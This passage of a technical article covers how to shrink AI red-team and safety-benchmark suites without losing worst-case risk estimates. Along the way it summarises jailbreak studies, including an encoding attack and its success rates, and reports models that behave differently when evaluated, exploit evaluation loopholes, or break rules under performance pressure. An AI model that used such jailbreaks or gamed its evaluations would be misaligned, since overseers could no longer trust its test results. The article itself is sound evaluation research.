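Under total variation at radius 0.05, the team can't treat the 900 attacks as removed, because their total weight is far larger than the radius. The estimate is 0.05 times the highest loss plus 0.95 times the average of the worst 95% of the distribution. Sampling works better here because that average covers nearly the whole suite. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.3, a random sample of 100 attacks estimates the average with a standard error of about 0.03, as long as the team runs enough trials of each attack. The cheap model then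 only has to help find the highest loss, and an error of 0.2 in that loss changes the estimate by 0.01.

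## Which red-team cases are redundant

Instead of measuring or predicting every loss, testers can drop redundant cases. A case may be called redundant because it is worded like another case, exploits the same weakness as another case, gives the same result on every model, or can be removed without changing the worst-case risk estimate. A scenario that meets the last criterion is called ineffective. The first three criteria are usually easier to check, but none of them guarantees that the estimate will stay the same.

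### Cases that look redundant

Even an exact copy can be effective. Suppose the evaluator of the coding assistant enters attack 1 twice by mistake, with half its weight on each copy. Under total variation at radius 0.3, removing one copy lowers the estimate from 0.59 to 0.55. The removal uses 0.05 of the radius to move probability from one copy to the other, which has the same loss. That 0.05 would otherwise move probability from attack 8, with a loss of 0.1, to attack 1, with a loss of 0.9. The evaluator should instead merge the copies by adding their weights, which keeps the estimate at 0.59.

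Merging prompts that are only similar is less safe, because their losses can differ. If attacks 1 and 2 are wordings of the same trick, giving their combined weight to attack 1 raises the estimate to 0.61, while giving it to attack 2 lowers the estimate to 0.51.

Sorting attacks by how they work has a similar problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a public benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It divides known attacks into eight categories and seventeen more specific mechanisms, and includes attacks from every category. This gives good coverage, but two attacks with the same mechanism can have very different losses. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports tests of 36 settings of one attack, which teaches a model a code and then makes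 a harmful request in it. On the small open model Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81 of 100 requests, and fifteen settings never succeeded. An evaluator who treated the settings as interchangeable could keep only one of those fifteen and report a maximum loss of 0 instead of 0.81.

A case can also matter for the worst-case estimate without showing which model is safer. If attack 1 succeeds 90% of the time on every model, it doesn't help rank them, but dropping it lowers the coding assistant's maximum loss from 0.9 to 0.7. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), which builds benchmarks by selecting from a large pool of attack prompts, mentions that prompts that work on every model might not be the best ones for separating safer models from less safe ones.

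The filter MLCommons used to choose requests for its benchmark can discard cases that matter to a worst-case estimate. The team ran about 12,000 harmful requests on 12 models, without any attack applied. They kept the requests that at least two models answered unsafely, ranked these by how many models answered safely, and took the top 75 in each hazard category. Human reviewers chose 24 of those. The filter therefore drops any request that only one model fails, and tends to drop those that most models fail. That suits a benchmark that measures how much attacks weaken working safeguards, but someone estimating the worst case for one particular model would want to keep both kinds of request.

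An attack can also be removable without duplicating another attack. For example, the evaluator can remove Attack 10 because it never succeeds against the coding assistant, but it could still be the suite's only test of its mechanism.

### When one success is enough

Some evaluators count a harmful behaviour as broken if any attack in the suite produces it. The score is then the share of behaviours that at least one attack breaks, which Maple, Kumar and Tapwal call union coverage. This is a worst-case risk estimate with an unusual ambiguity set. Each behaviour b keeps its weight q_b, but within each behaviour the attacker can put all the probability on whichever attack works best:

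Score = Σ q_b × (highest loss of any attack on b), summed over the behaviours

Suppose a suite has six behaviours and four attacks.

| Attack | Behaviours it breaks |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 3, 4 |
| C | 4, 5 |
| D | 5, 6 |

The four attacks together break all six behaviours. Only A breaks behaviours 1 and 2, and only D breaks behaviour 6, so the evaluator must keep both. A and D break every behaviour except 4, which either B or C can break. The smallest sets that keep the score are therefore A, B and D, or A, C and D. The evaluator can drop B or C but not both, as with attacks 7 and 8 in the ten-attack suite.

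Finding the fewest attacks that keep the score unchanged is a set-cover problem. *RandSet* (2026), a paper on shrinking collections of inputs for testing software, notes that this problem is NP-hard. The usual shortcut is greedy selection, which repeatedly picks the attack that breaks the most behaviours not yet broken. In the example, it picks A first because A breaks three behaviours. C and D would then each add two, and B only one. Whether it picks C or D next, it finishes with three attacks, the minimum.

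Greedy selection can also pick too many attacks. Suppose one attack breaks behaviours 1 to 3, another breaks 4 to 6, and a third breaks 2 to 5. The greedy method picks the third attack first because it breaks the most behaviours, then has to add the other two to cover behaviours 1 and 6. Those two would have been enough. A final pass that checks whether each chosen attack can be dropped would remove the redundant one here.

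According to *RandSet*, the greedy method uses at most H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the minimum number of attacks for m behaviours. That factor is 2.45 for six behaviours and 5.19 for a hundred. No fast method is likely to offer a much better guarantee, because guaranteeing a factor even slightly better than the natural logarithm of m is NP-hard. The guarantee is not very important for a small suite, because a computer can check every possible set, of which there are 4,095 for twelve attacks.

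If an evaluator can run only a fixed number of attacks, the problem changes slightly to choosing the ones that together break the most behaviours. *KEVGraph* (2026), which uses the greedy method to choose software security fixes, cites a guarantee that the method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. If the best six attacks would break 90 behaviours, the six chosen by the greedy method would break at least 57.

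*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of greedy selection, but ranks attacks by how useful they are to a defender. This takes more work, because the method has to measure the value of each candidate addition. Choosing k attacks out of n takes nk − k(k − 1)/2 measurements, or 201 for six attacks out of 36. Set cover needs only one table of which attacks break which behaviours.

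Set cover is the right problem only if each attack takes a fixed amount of work, such as implementing it. If the work depends on the number of runs, the evaluator can save more by choosing individual runs instead of whole attacks. Testing four attacks on six behaviours takes 24 runs, and dropping C reduces this to 18. One successful attack per behaviour is enough to keep the score unchanged, so the evaluator needs only six runs: A on behaviours 1, 2 and 3, B on behaviour 4, and D on behaviours 5 and 6.

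### How much attacks overlap

How many attacks an evaluator can drop depends on how often the attacks succeed on the same requests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal measured this for variants of two attacks, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. In one of the attacks, a second model rewrites the request over one to three rounds, following one of three instruction templates. The table shows the share of requests on which the best template succeeded and the share on which at least one of the three did. We calculated the last column, which shows what the second share would be if the templates' successes were statistically independent.

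| Model | Rounds | Best template | Any template | Any template, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 75% | 93% | 96% |

The templates overlap only slightly more than independent attacks would, so dropping any of them would probably lower the score. Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement each other, but their comparison gives the full set three attempts and the best template only one. Running the best template three times might, by chance, break many of the requests it missed the first time. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator would have to run the best template as many times as all the templates together.

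The coding attack shows a similar gap on all three models tested, and its results show that a reduced set can transfer badly. The table compares all 36 settings with two groups of six.

| Settings kept | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single setting | 81% | 52% | 17% |
| All 36 | 100% | 85% | 43% |
| The six with the fewest worked examples | 96% | 40% | 6% |
| The six with the lightest encoding | 95% | 83% | 31% |

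On Mistral-7B, either group of six keeps nearly the whole score, and the group with the fewest worked examples keeps slightly more. On Llama-3.1-8B, that same group finds only 6 of the 43 requests that the full set breaks. An evaluator using only the Mistral-7B results could not have predicted this drop.

Both groups of results come from small open models and concern variants of one attack, so they don't show how much unrelated attacks overlap on a current frontier system. They do raise a question about the MLCommons benchmark, whose team chose the configurations of each attack that succeeded most often on three development models. This may leave out a weaker variant that works on requests where the chosen ones fail.

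### Short tests from item response theory

Most research on shortening AI safety benchmarks has a different goal, which is to reproduce a model's average score or its rank among other models. Much of it uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. The largest such analysis of safety benchmarks so far, according to its authors, is by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They ran 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks on up to 192 language models and marked each response as safe or unsafe. (For two of the benchmarks' topics, the desired response was a truthful answer, or an answer to a harmless question that looks harmful.)

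For each benchmark, they fitted a model with one number per language model and two per prompt. The probability that a language model with ability θ gives the desired response to a prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability θ at which the desired response has a 50% chance. The discrimination a sets how quickly that chance, P, rises with ability. A prompt's information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much the response helps estimate θ. It is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, and near zero when the language model almost always passes or almost always fails.

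Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped unanswered prompts and prompts on which all the models agreed, which left 5,067. From these they built a fixed test, which uses the same informative prompts for every language model, and an adaptive test, which picks the most informative prompt for the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate after each response, and repeats. They fitted everything on 75% of the language models, tested it on the other 25%, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

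The eight benchmarks measure about three separate abilities, so the researchers built a fixed test of 25 prompts for each ability. The 75 prompts are under 2% of the suite. The table compares them with random sets of the same size.

| Ability | Error, chosen prompts | Error, random prompts | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
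| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The gain is clear for truthfulness and tiny for contextual harm. Adaptive tests did better at very small sizes. With about ten prompts, they estimated the scores on three of the benchmarks with 18–34% less error than ten random prompts did, and reproduced the rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. But at 50 prompts, random selection matched or beat the adaptive test's score estimates on five of the eight benchmarks.

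The choice of what to average mattered as much as the choice of prompts. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so when two refusal benchmarks are averaged with one that rewards answering harmless requests, the scores partly cancel out. With 25 adaptive prompts, reversing the third benchmark's score raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.96.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found an even larger reduction on AIR-Bench 2024. They ranked ten held-out models using six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694, and the result had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from the full benchmark. But random selection did as well or better on two of their six benchmarks, and they judged every method by rank correlation alone.

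### Why a good ranking can miss the worst failure

A worst-case estimate can depend on one unusual failure, unlike a ranking, which depends on how models compare on average. Suppose an evaluator has tested three models with four attacks.

| Model | Attack E | Attack F | Attack G | Attack H | Mean loss | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
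| Z | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Attack E alone ranks the models exactly as the mean loss does. Attack H is the worst single attack for reproducing that ranking because it puts model X, the best model by mean loss, last. A method designed to preserve the ranking will therefore drop attack H. But model X's maximum loss comes from attack H. Without that attack, the maximum falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and model X appears to have the lowest maximum loss of any model when it actually has the highest.

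Choosing prompts by item response theory makes this kind of miss more likely, because it gives low priority to prompts where a failure would be surprising. For a language model with an ability of 2, a prompt with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.5 has an information value of 0.56. A prompt with the same discrimination but a difficulty of −1, which the model should pass 99% of the time, has a value of 0.02. An adaptive test will therefore leave the easy prompt until very late, even though a failure there could be the most important result in the suite.

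Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use such surprises to detect models that behave more cautiously when they are being evaluated. Their "person-fit" statistic flags a model whose failures don't match its estimated ability, for example because it fails easy prompts and passes hard ones. To test it, they instructed some models to behave more cautiously only on certain prompts. The statistic flagged at least 80% of those runs, with a 10% false-alarm rate. A similar check might alert an evaluator to an unusual failure that a model's ability score doesn't reflect, but only if the evaluator has run the prompt that reveals it.

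AIR-Bench 2024 covers 314 fine-grained risk categories, so if each prompt belongs to one category, a six-prompt test leaves at least 308 categories untested. Even the full benchmark's average would hardly change if a model failed every prompt in one of those categories, because a category has about 18 prompts, or 0.3% of the total.

### Where compression fails

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on benchmark compression, the general name for estimating a full benchmark's result from part of it. It reports that for several widely used benchmarks of general ability, fewer than 20% of the test items can give results close to the full set's.

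Many of the methods choose items based on earlier models' responses, which works only if new models fail in similar patterns. When new models are much better than the old ones, the methods' advantage over random selection may shrink (Zhang et al., 2025, cited in the survey). Methods that skip whole benchmarks and predict the missing scores from others have the same weakness. Methods that choose items by their text don't rely on old responses, but items that look different can still test similar abilities.

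Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, derived an approximate formula for the error of a random subset. Most subsets give small errors, but a few give much larger ones, and testing more models doesn't remove this instability. They designed their method, BestRand, to make the large errors rarer.

Those errors are in a benchmark's overall score. Errors in a maximum that depends on a single prompt are normally large, because an evaluator who picks 75 of 5,067 prompts at random has a 1.5% chance of including that prompt.

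Some adaptive methods in the survey come closer to providing a worst-case estimate because they direct more tests to rare failures. They then correct for the uneven selection to recover the benchmark's score, so an evaluator who wants the worst case would have to use the failures rather than the corrected score.

### Lessons from software tests

Software engineers also shorten test suites to save time and money. *Analyzing the reduction of test suite redundancy* (Pill, Jehan and colleagues, 2015) studied algorithms that drop redundant tests while preserving the suite's coverage or mutation score. Coverage is the share of the program, for example its lines of code, that the tests run. A mutation score is the share of small, deliberately introduced errors that the tests detect.

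Preserving coverage with as few tests as possible is again a set-cover problem, with lines of code in place of behaviours. But a shorter suite with the same coverage may not find the same faults. Suppose two tests run the same line, which divides by a number the user enters. One test enters 5 and the other enters 0. Both cover the line, but only the second reveals the crash. Keeping one attack per mechanism can likewise discard an attack that reveals a failure the kept one misses.

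The mutation score is a more direct check, because it counts errors that the tests detect. An AI evaluator could do something similar by adding known weaknesses to copies of a model and checking that the reduced suite still finds them. This would test the suite only against the weaknesses someone thought to add, and real ones may differ.

### Effective scenarios in a red-team suite

Ling, Lin and colleagues' survey defines compression broadly enough to include a worst-case estimate. Under this definition, a partial evaluation must use fewer resources than the full one and give a result within ε of the full result, which can be any summary of the outcomes. The safety studies described above, however, focus on scores and rankings. Bayraksan, Rahimian, Zhou and their co-authors developed the conditions for effective scenarios and tested them on planning and investment problems. None of these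 works applies the conditions to an AI red-team suite, though others may have.

The conditions are easy to apply to a fixed system, even using published results. The table treats each of the 36 settings of the coding attack on Mistral-7B as an equally likely scenario, with its success rate over the 100 requests as the loss. We calculated the estimates and counts from the success rates that Maple, Kumar and Tapwal report, except for the union coverage of 100%, which they report directly.

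| Measure | Estimate | Smallest number of settings that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.9% | 36 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | 24.0% | 33 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 74.7% | 4 |
| Maximum | 81% | 1 |
| Union coverage | 100% | At least 2 |

Fifteen of the settings never succeed, but only three of those can be removed without changing the worst-case estimate under total variation. Four settings are enough to keep the CVaR unchanged. Both results assume that the success rates are exact, although each rate comes from one response per request and the two best settings differ by only one successful request.

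Success rates alone aren't enough to determine how many settings union coverage needs. The best setting misses 19 requests, so at least one more setting is necessary, but finding the minimum requires a record of which settings broke which requests. Outsiders often can't get such records. The MLCommons team withholds the attack prompts and which attacks it assigned to which requests, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train against the test. It also withholds each system's results by attack category until it can report them with margins of error. It keeps the full records for authorised auditors, who could work out which attacks are redundant for a given system and estimate.

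## When a reduced set stops representing the full suite

A preserving set, such as the four settings that keep the CVaR unchanged for Mistral-7B, is valid only for the system, measured losses, ambiguity set and radius or tail share used to choose it. If any of these changes, the reduced set can give the wrong estimate, and its results alone may not reveal the error.

### What can change

Suppose an update to the coding assistant cuts attack 1's loss from 0.9 to 0.1 but adds a tool that lets attack 10, which never used to work, succeed 95% of the time. The other eight losses stay the same. The table compares the full suite with the attacks that preserved each estimate before the update.

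| Measure | Attacks kept | Before the update | After, kept attacks only | After, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, ρ = 0.3 | 1 to 7 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 1 to 3 | 0.733 | 0.467 | 0.75 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

All three reduced suites show a large improvement, even though the three full-suite risk estimates rise slightly. The smallest suite is the most misleading because its only attack is the one the developer fixed.

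A reduced suite may not preserve the estimate at a new radius, even if the system stays the same. For example, if the evaluator drops the three attacks that were removable at radius 0.3 and rescales the weights of the other seven, the estimate at radius 0.1 is 0.537 instead of the full suite's 0.425.

Changing the nominal weights has a similar effect. Suppose that, in the usage logs, attackers choose attack 8 in 40% of attempts and split the rest evenly among the other nine. Removing attacks 8, 9 and 10 would then require moving 0.53 of the probability, well over the radius of 0.3, even though no loss has changed.

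The losses depend on the scoring rule. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, first counted an attack as successful whenever the model didn't refuse, and later required the response to be harmful as well. This change lowered the measured success rate of copyright attacks from 100% against all four generations of Google's Gemma models to between 16% and 34%, and copyright was no longer the worst category for any generation.

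### How far failures carry over

Mitra's main experiment tested whether attacks on one model generation work on another. An automated search built three collections of attacks against each Gemma generation, and Mitra replayed each collection on the other three generations. The attacks succeeded 12% to 34% of the time against the generation they were built for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% against any other.

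Part of that gap comes from the search method, which tailored each collection to one model. Attacks that people write with many models in mind may carry over better. The scoring is also uncertain, since a larger model's labels matched only 34 of the 46 "harmful" labels that Mitra checked.

Suppose an evaluator had used the category results for Gemma 1 to choose a reduced suite, keeping only cybercrime, the worst category. That suite would have given the correct maximum for Gemma 2 (47%) and Gemma 3 (83%), because cybercrime was also their worst category. For Gemma 4 it would have given 2%, while misinformation attacks succeeded 53% of the time. These rates are averages over three searches, and results varied widely between searches (Gemma 2's cybercrime rate ranged from 11% to 81%), but the drop to 2% is too large to dismiss.

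*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison because every model faced the same 40 scenarios, each in two wordings. Each scenario pressures an agent to meet a performance target that it can reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. From one model to its successor, the failure rate fell in five of nine product families and rose in the other four. Only the rises for Grok (40% to 63%) and GPT (6% to 21%) were clearly larger than sampling noise.

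The GPT figures correspond to 5 failed runs for GPT-5.1 and 17 for GPT-5.5. An evaluator who kept only the 5 runs that GPT-5.1 failed would have missed at least 12 of GPT-5.5's failures.

*JailMeter* (2026) reports that eleven published jailbreak methods generally succeeded less often against newer Llama and GPT models than against older ones. A suite of old attacks will therefore tend to show progress with each release, even if developers have only blocked the attacks they know about and not fixed the underlying weaknesses.

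### Training against the kept tests

A developer can make a small fixed set unreliable by training on it. If training reduces the losses of attacks 1 to 7 to zero, the reduced suite gives an estimate of 0. That estimate is nearly right if the model has learned to protect the password in general, since the full suite gives 0.045. But if the model has learned only to recognise those seven prompts, a reworded attack 1 may still succeed 90% of the time, and neither suite will show it.

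Kaur calls these two outcomes structural safety, which holds when the attack changes, and behavioural safety, which covers only particular wordings. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold some test prompts under controlled access so developers can't train on them.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, measured how far a fix for a fixed set of cases extends to new ones. Their method, SafeAudit, gives an AI agent safety rules instead of training it:

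1. For each case in an existing benchmark, a language model writes a rule that stops the agent's unsafe behaviour in that case.
2. A greedy set-cover algorithm picks a small group of rules, and people remove the duplicates. With all the remaining rules in its instructions, the agent no longer fails any case in the benchmark.
3. A language model writes 500 new cases for the same tools, made up of 25 patterns of tool use with 20 cases each. The danger usually comes from an ambiguous request or outdated information, not from a malicious user.
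4. The researchers add the rules one at a time and drop each new case that becomes safe. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 cases that are still unsafe at the end.

The paper's experiment used three benchmarks, with four environments (such as email or travel booking) from each. The table shows the uncovered rates, which we averaged over each benchmark's four environments.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
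|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues summarise their results by saying that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour was left uncovered. The average is 31%, but 17 of the 36 combinations of model and environment fall below 20%. Some stronger models had lower rates. GPT-5's ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% across five environments, while Qwen3-32B's ranged from 28% to 46%.

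A language model wrote the cases to provoke failures and another judged the results, so these figures don't measure how often failures happen in real use. Still, GPT-5 failed about one in ten new cases with rules meant to cover the whole benchmark, and rules drawn from a reduced set would probably cover less.

Models may also behave differently in tests even if they were never trained on the test prompts. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

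### One scenario and a thousand draws

Even when nothing changes, a reduced set can keep the estimate but lose the evidence for it. The scenario approach, a method from optimisation and control engineering, makes this distinction precise. In *Uncertain Convex Programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) study designs that must work under a very large or infinite number of conditions. They draw N conditions at random, find the best design for those, and give an upper bound on the share of all conditions in which it fails.

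The argument is short when the estimate is a maximum. Suppose an evaluator draws N scenarios independently from a population and records the highest loss. Let t be the loss that a share ε of the population reaches or exceeds. More than ε of the population can be worse than the observed maximum only if all N draws fell below t. Each draw does so with probability 1 − ε, so the chance that they all do is

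(1 − ε)^N

With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.003, this is just under 0.05. The evaluator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of the population is worse than the worst of the 1,000 tests.

One scenario is enough to reproduce that maximum, and the other 999 results don't change it. But the claim about the population depends on the evaluator having drawn and run all 1,000. If the evaluator had drawn and run only one, the same formula would support only ε = 95%.

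Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, give the general bound. Let d be the number of quantities someone chooses using the N scenarios, and V the share of the population in which the resulting solution fails. If the problem is convex and the draws are independent, then

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

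where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, show how a worst case fits this form: find the smallest number h that is at least as large as every loss. For a fixed system, h is the only quantity chosen, so d = 1 and the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N. If a developer also tunes two settings on the same 1,000 scenarios, d is 3 and the supported ε rises to about 0.63%.

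Campi, Garatti and Prandini consider the confidence level almost irrelevant in practice, because the number of scenarios N grows only logarithmically as the permitted chance of error shrinks. This makes sense when a computer can simulate the scenarios quickly. An evaluator who pays for each test may disagree, since raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% at ε = 0.3% increases the number of tests from 998 to about 2,300.

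Campi and Garatti recall that at most d scenarios can be support constraints, the theory's counterpart of effective scenarios. In one of their examples, they find the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points. Three of the points determine the strip, but the guarantee that it contains at least 99% of the population depends on having drawn all 1,650.

*Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) extends the idea to many other rules that reduce N observations to a smaller set of k. The main condition is that if the rule doesn't choose a subset now, it can't choose that subset after another observation arrives. The paper's upper limit on the chance that a new observation would change the kept set approaches k/N as N grows.

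For example, a rule that keeps the 50 highest-loss scenarios out of 1,000 has a k/N of 5%. If the 50 came from only 100 scenarios, k/N would be 50%. Someone who receives the 50 scenarios without a record of N can't tell which percentage applies.

### Why hand-picked attacks don't qualify

All these guarantees assume that the scenarios are independent draws from one probability distribution. A typical red-team suite isn't a random sample of any population, because testers build on successful attacks and search where they expect problems, so the formula can't provide a value of ε. A skilled tester may well find a higher maximum than 1,000 random draws would, but the theorem gives no bound on what the tester missed.

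Similar prompts also provide less evidence than independent ones. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of prompts per template and c is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts provide about as much evidence as 294 independent ones. As a rough guide, the supported ε rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

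An evaluator can meet the assumption by assembling a large pool of prompts and drawing from it at random. The claim then covers only the pool, and it doesn't limit how harmful the remaining 0.3% can be.

### How far a clean result can shift belief

Kaur studies how much a run with no failures should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the system either fails at an unacceptable rate p_u or at a lower, acceptable rate p_s. A clean run of n independent trials multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

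Λ = ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))ⁿ

When the two failure rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of AdvBench's 520 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold (a factor of 0.073). When they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it barely changes the odds (a factor of 0.77).

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds, given a fixed testing budget. If the budget allows 100,000 trials and the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, a run with no failures can't halve the odds that the true rate is the unacceptable one once that rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers need other kinds of evidence rather than larger benchmarks.

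By the same formula, a shorter suite gives weaker evidence about the failure rate. A clean run of 1,000 independent trials cuts the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 154, while a clean run of 50 cuts them by a factor of only 1.3.

But a reduced set contains tests that the old system failed, and these can be more informative than ordinary prompts. Kaur's general version of the formula uses the chance that a test produces a failure in an unsafe system and in an acceptable one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, one test without a failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. With ordinary prompts, where the chances might be 0.1% and 0.05%, the same reduction takes about 4,400 prompts without a failure.

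Attack 1 succeeded in 90% of trials against the old coding assistant, so if it fails in a few reruns against the new one, that is strong evidence that the developer has fixed that weakness. Those reruns provide almost no evidence about whether attack 10 now works.

Kaur also audited eight public suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. If a system's true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures is below 5% on seven of the eight. At a rate of 0.1%, that chance is 59% on AdvBench and 12% on the largest suite. When used to compare two models, the suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

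The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite. Kaur assumes the failure rates, treats the prompts as independent, and applies one calculation to suites that measure different things. For example, XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench, the largest suite, is a multiple-choice test. The results therefore show what suites of these sizes could establish under these assumptions, but they don't measure each benchmark's quality.

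### Safeguards for a reduced suite

The easiest safeguard is to archive the full run, including every prompt, response, loss and nominal weight, and the versions of the system and grader. With all ten losses, an evaluator can calculate the estimate at a new radius or under new weights without rerunning any scenarios. A new grader can also rescore the stored responses.

Kaur gives an example of information lost in a summary. For its Claude 2 model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rate per response.

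Comparisons over time also depend on the archive. In the MLCommons benchmark, attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 in an earlier release. Maple and colleagues warn that this is not direct evidence that models became safer, because the systems, prompts, attacks and graders all changed. Rerunning the old suite with the old grader on the new systems would help separate these causes.

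An archive can't show how a new version behaves, so the evaluator also needs to rerun the full suite periodically. The failures that appeared in GPT-5.5 but not in GPT-5.1 are the best evidence for this. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) suggests that the reruns shouldn't be too far apart. In three model families, the gap between the functionality and the security of generated code widened in a middle version and narrowed by the newest, so a comparison of only the first and newest versions would have missed the setback.

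Mitra recommends a full re-evaluation after any major change to a model's architecture. Providers may also change a model without announcing it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests such a change as the cause, but ordinary randomness in the model's output could also explain a single failure.

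An evaluator can rerun the full suite periodically and still save work. If a reduced suite keeps 50 of 1,000 scenarios and the evaluator runs the full suite on every fifth version and the reduced suite on the rest, testing takes 24% of the work of running the full suite every time, assuming every scenario takes the same amount of work.

Between full reruns, the evaluator can add a random sample of the dropped scenarios to each run. Because the evaluator draws these scenarios at random from a known list, the scenario bound applies even if people hand-picked the original suite.

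A random sample of the dropped scenarios detects widespread changes better than isolated ones, as does the sample that checks a low-compute model's screening. If an update has made 20 of 950 dropped scenarios dangerous, a sample of 50 has a 66% chance of including at least one of them. If only one has become dangerous, the chance is 5%, and drawing a new sample for each of five versions raises it to only 24%.

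None of these methods can find an attack that was never in the suite. Finding one requires a fresh search. In Mitra's experiment, 400 fixed prompts succeeded 5% to 11% of the time, and the search raised the success rate by 8 to 22 percentage points. The fixed prompts succeeded 11.3% of the time against Gemma 3 and at most 5.2% against the other models, which contradicts Mitra's claim that static benchmarks would miss Gemma 3's setback entirely. The ranking based on the fixed prompts was right, but the success rates were much too low.

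SafeAudit's results support fresh search more directly, because its new cases exposed failures that rules covering an entire benchmark didn't prevent. The results of a search depend on its length and quality, so an evaluator should report them separately from the preserved estimate. The evaluator can add any new attacks to the suite at the next full run, but then has to set the nominal weights again and find a new preserving set.
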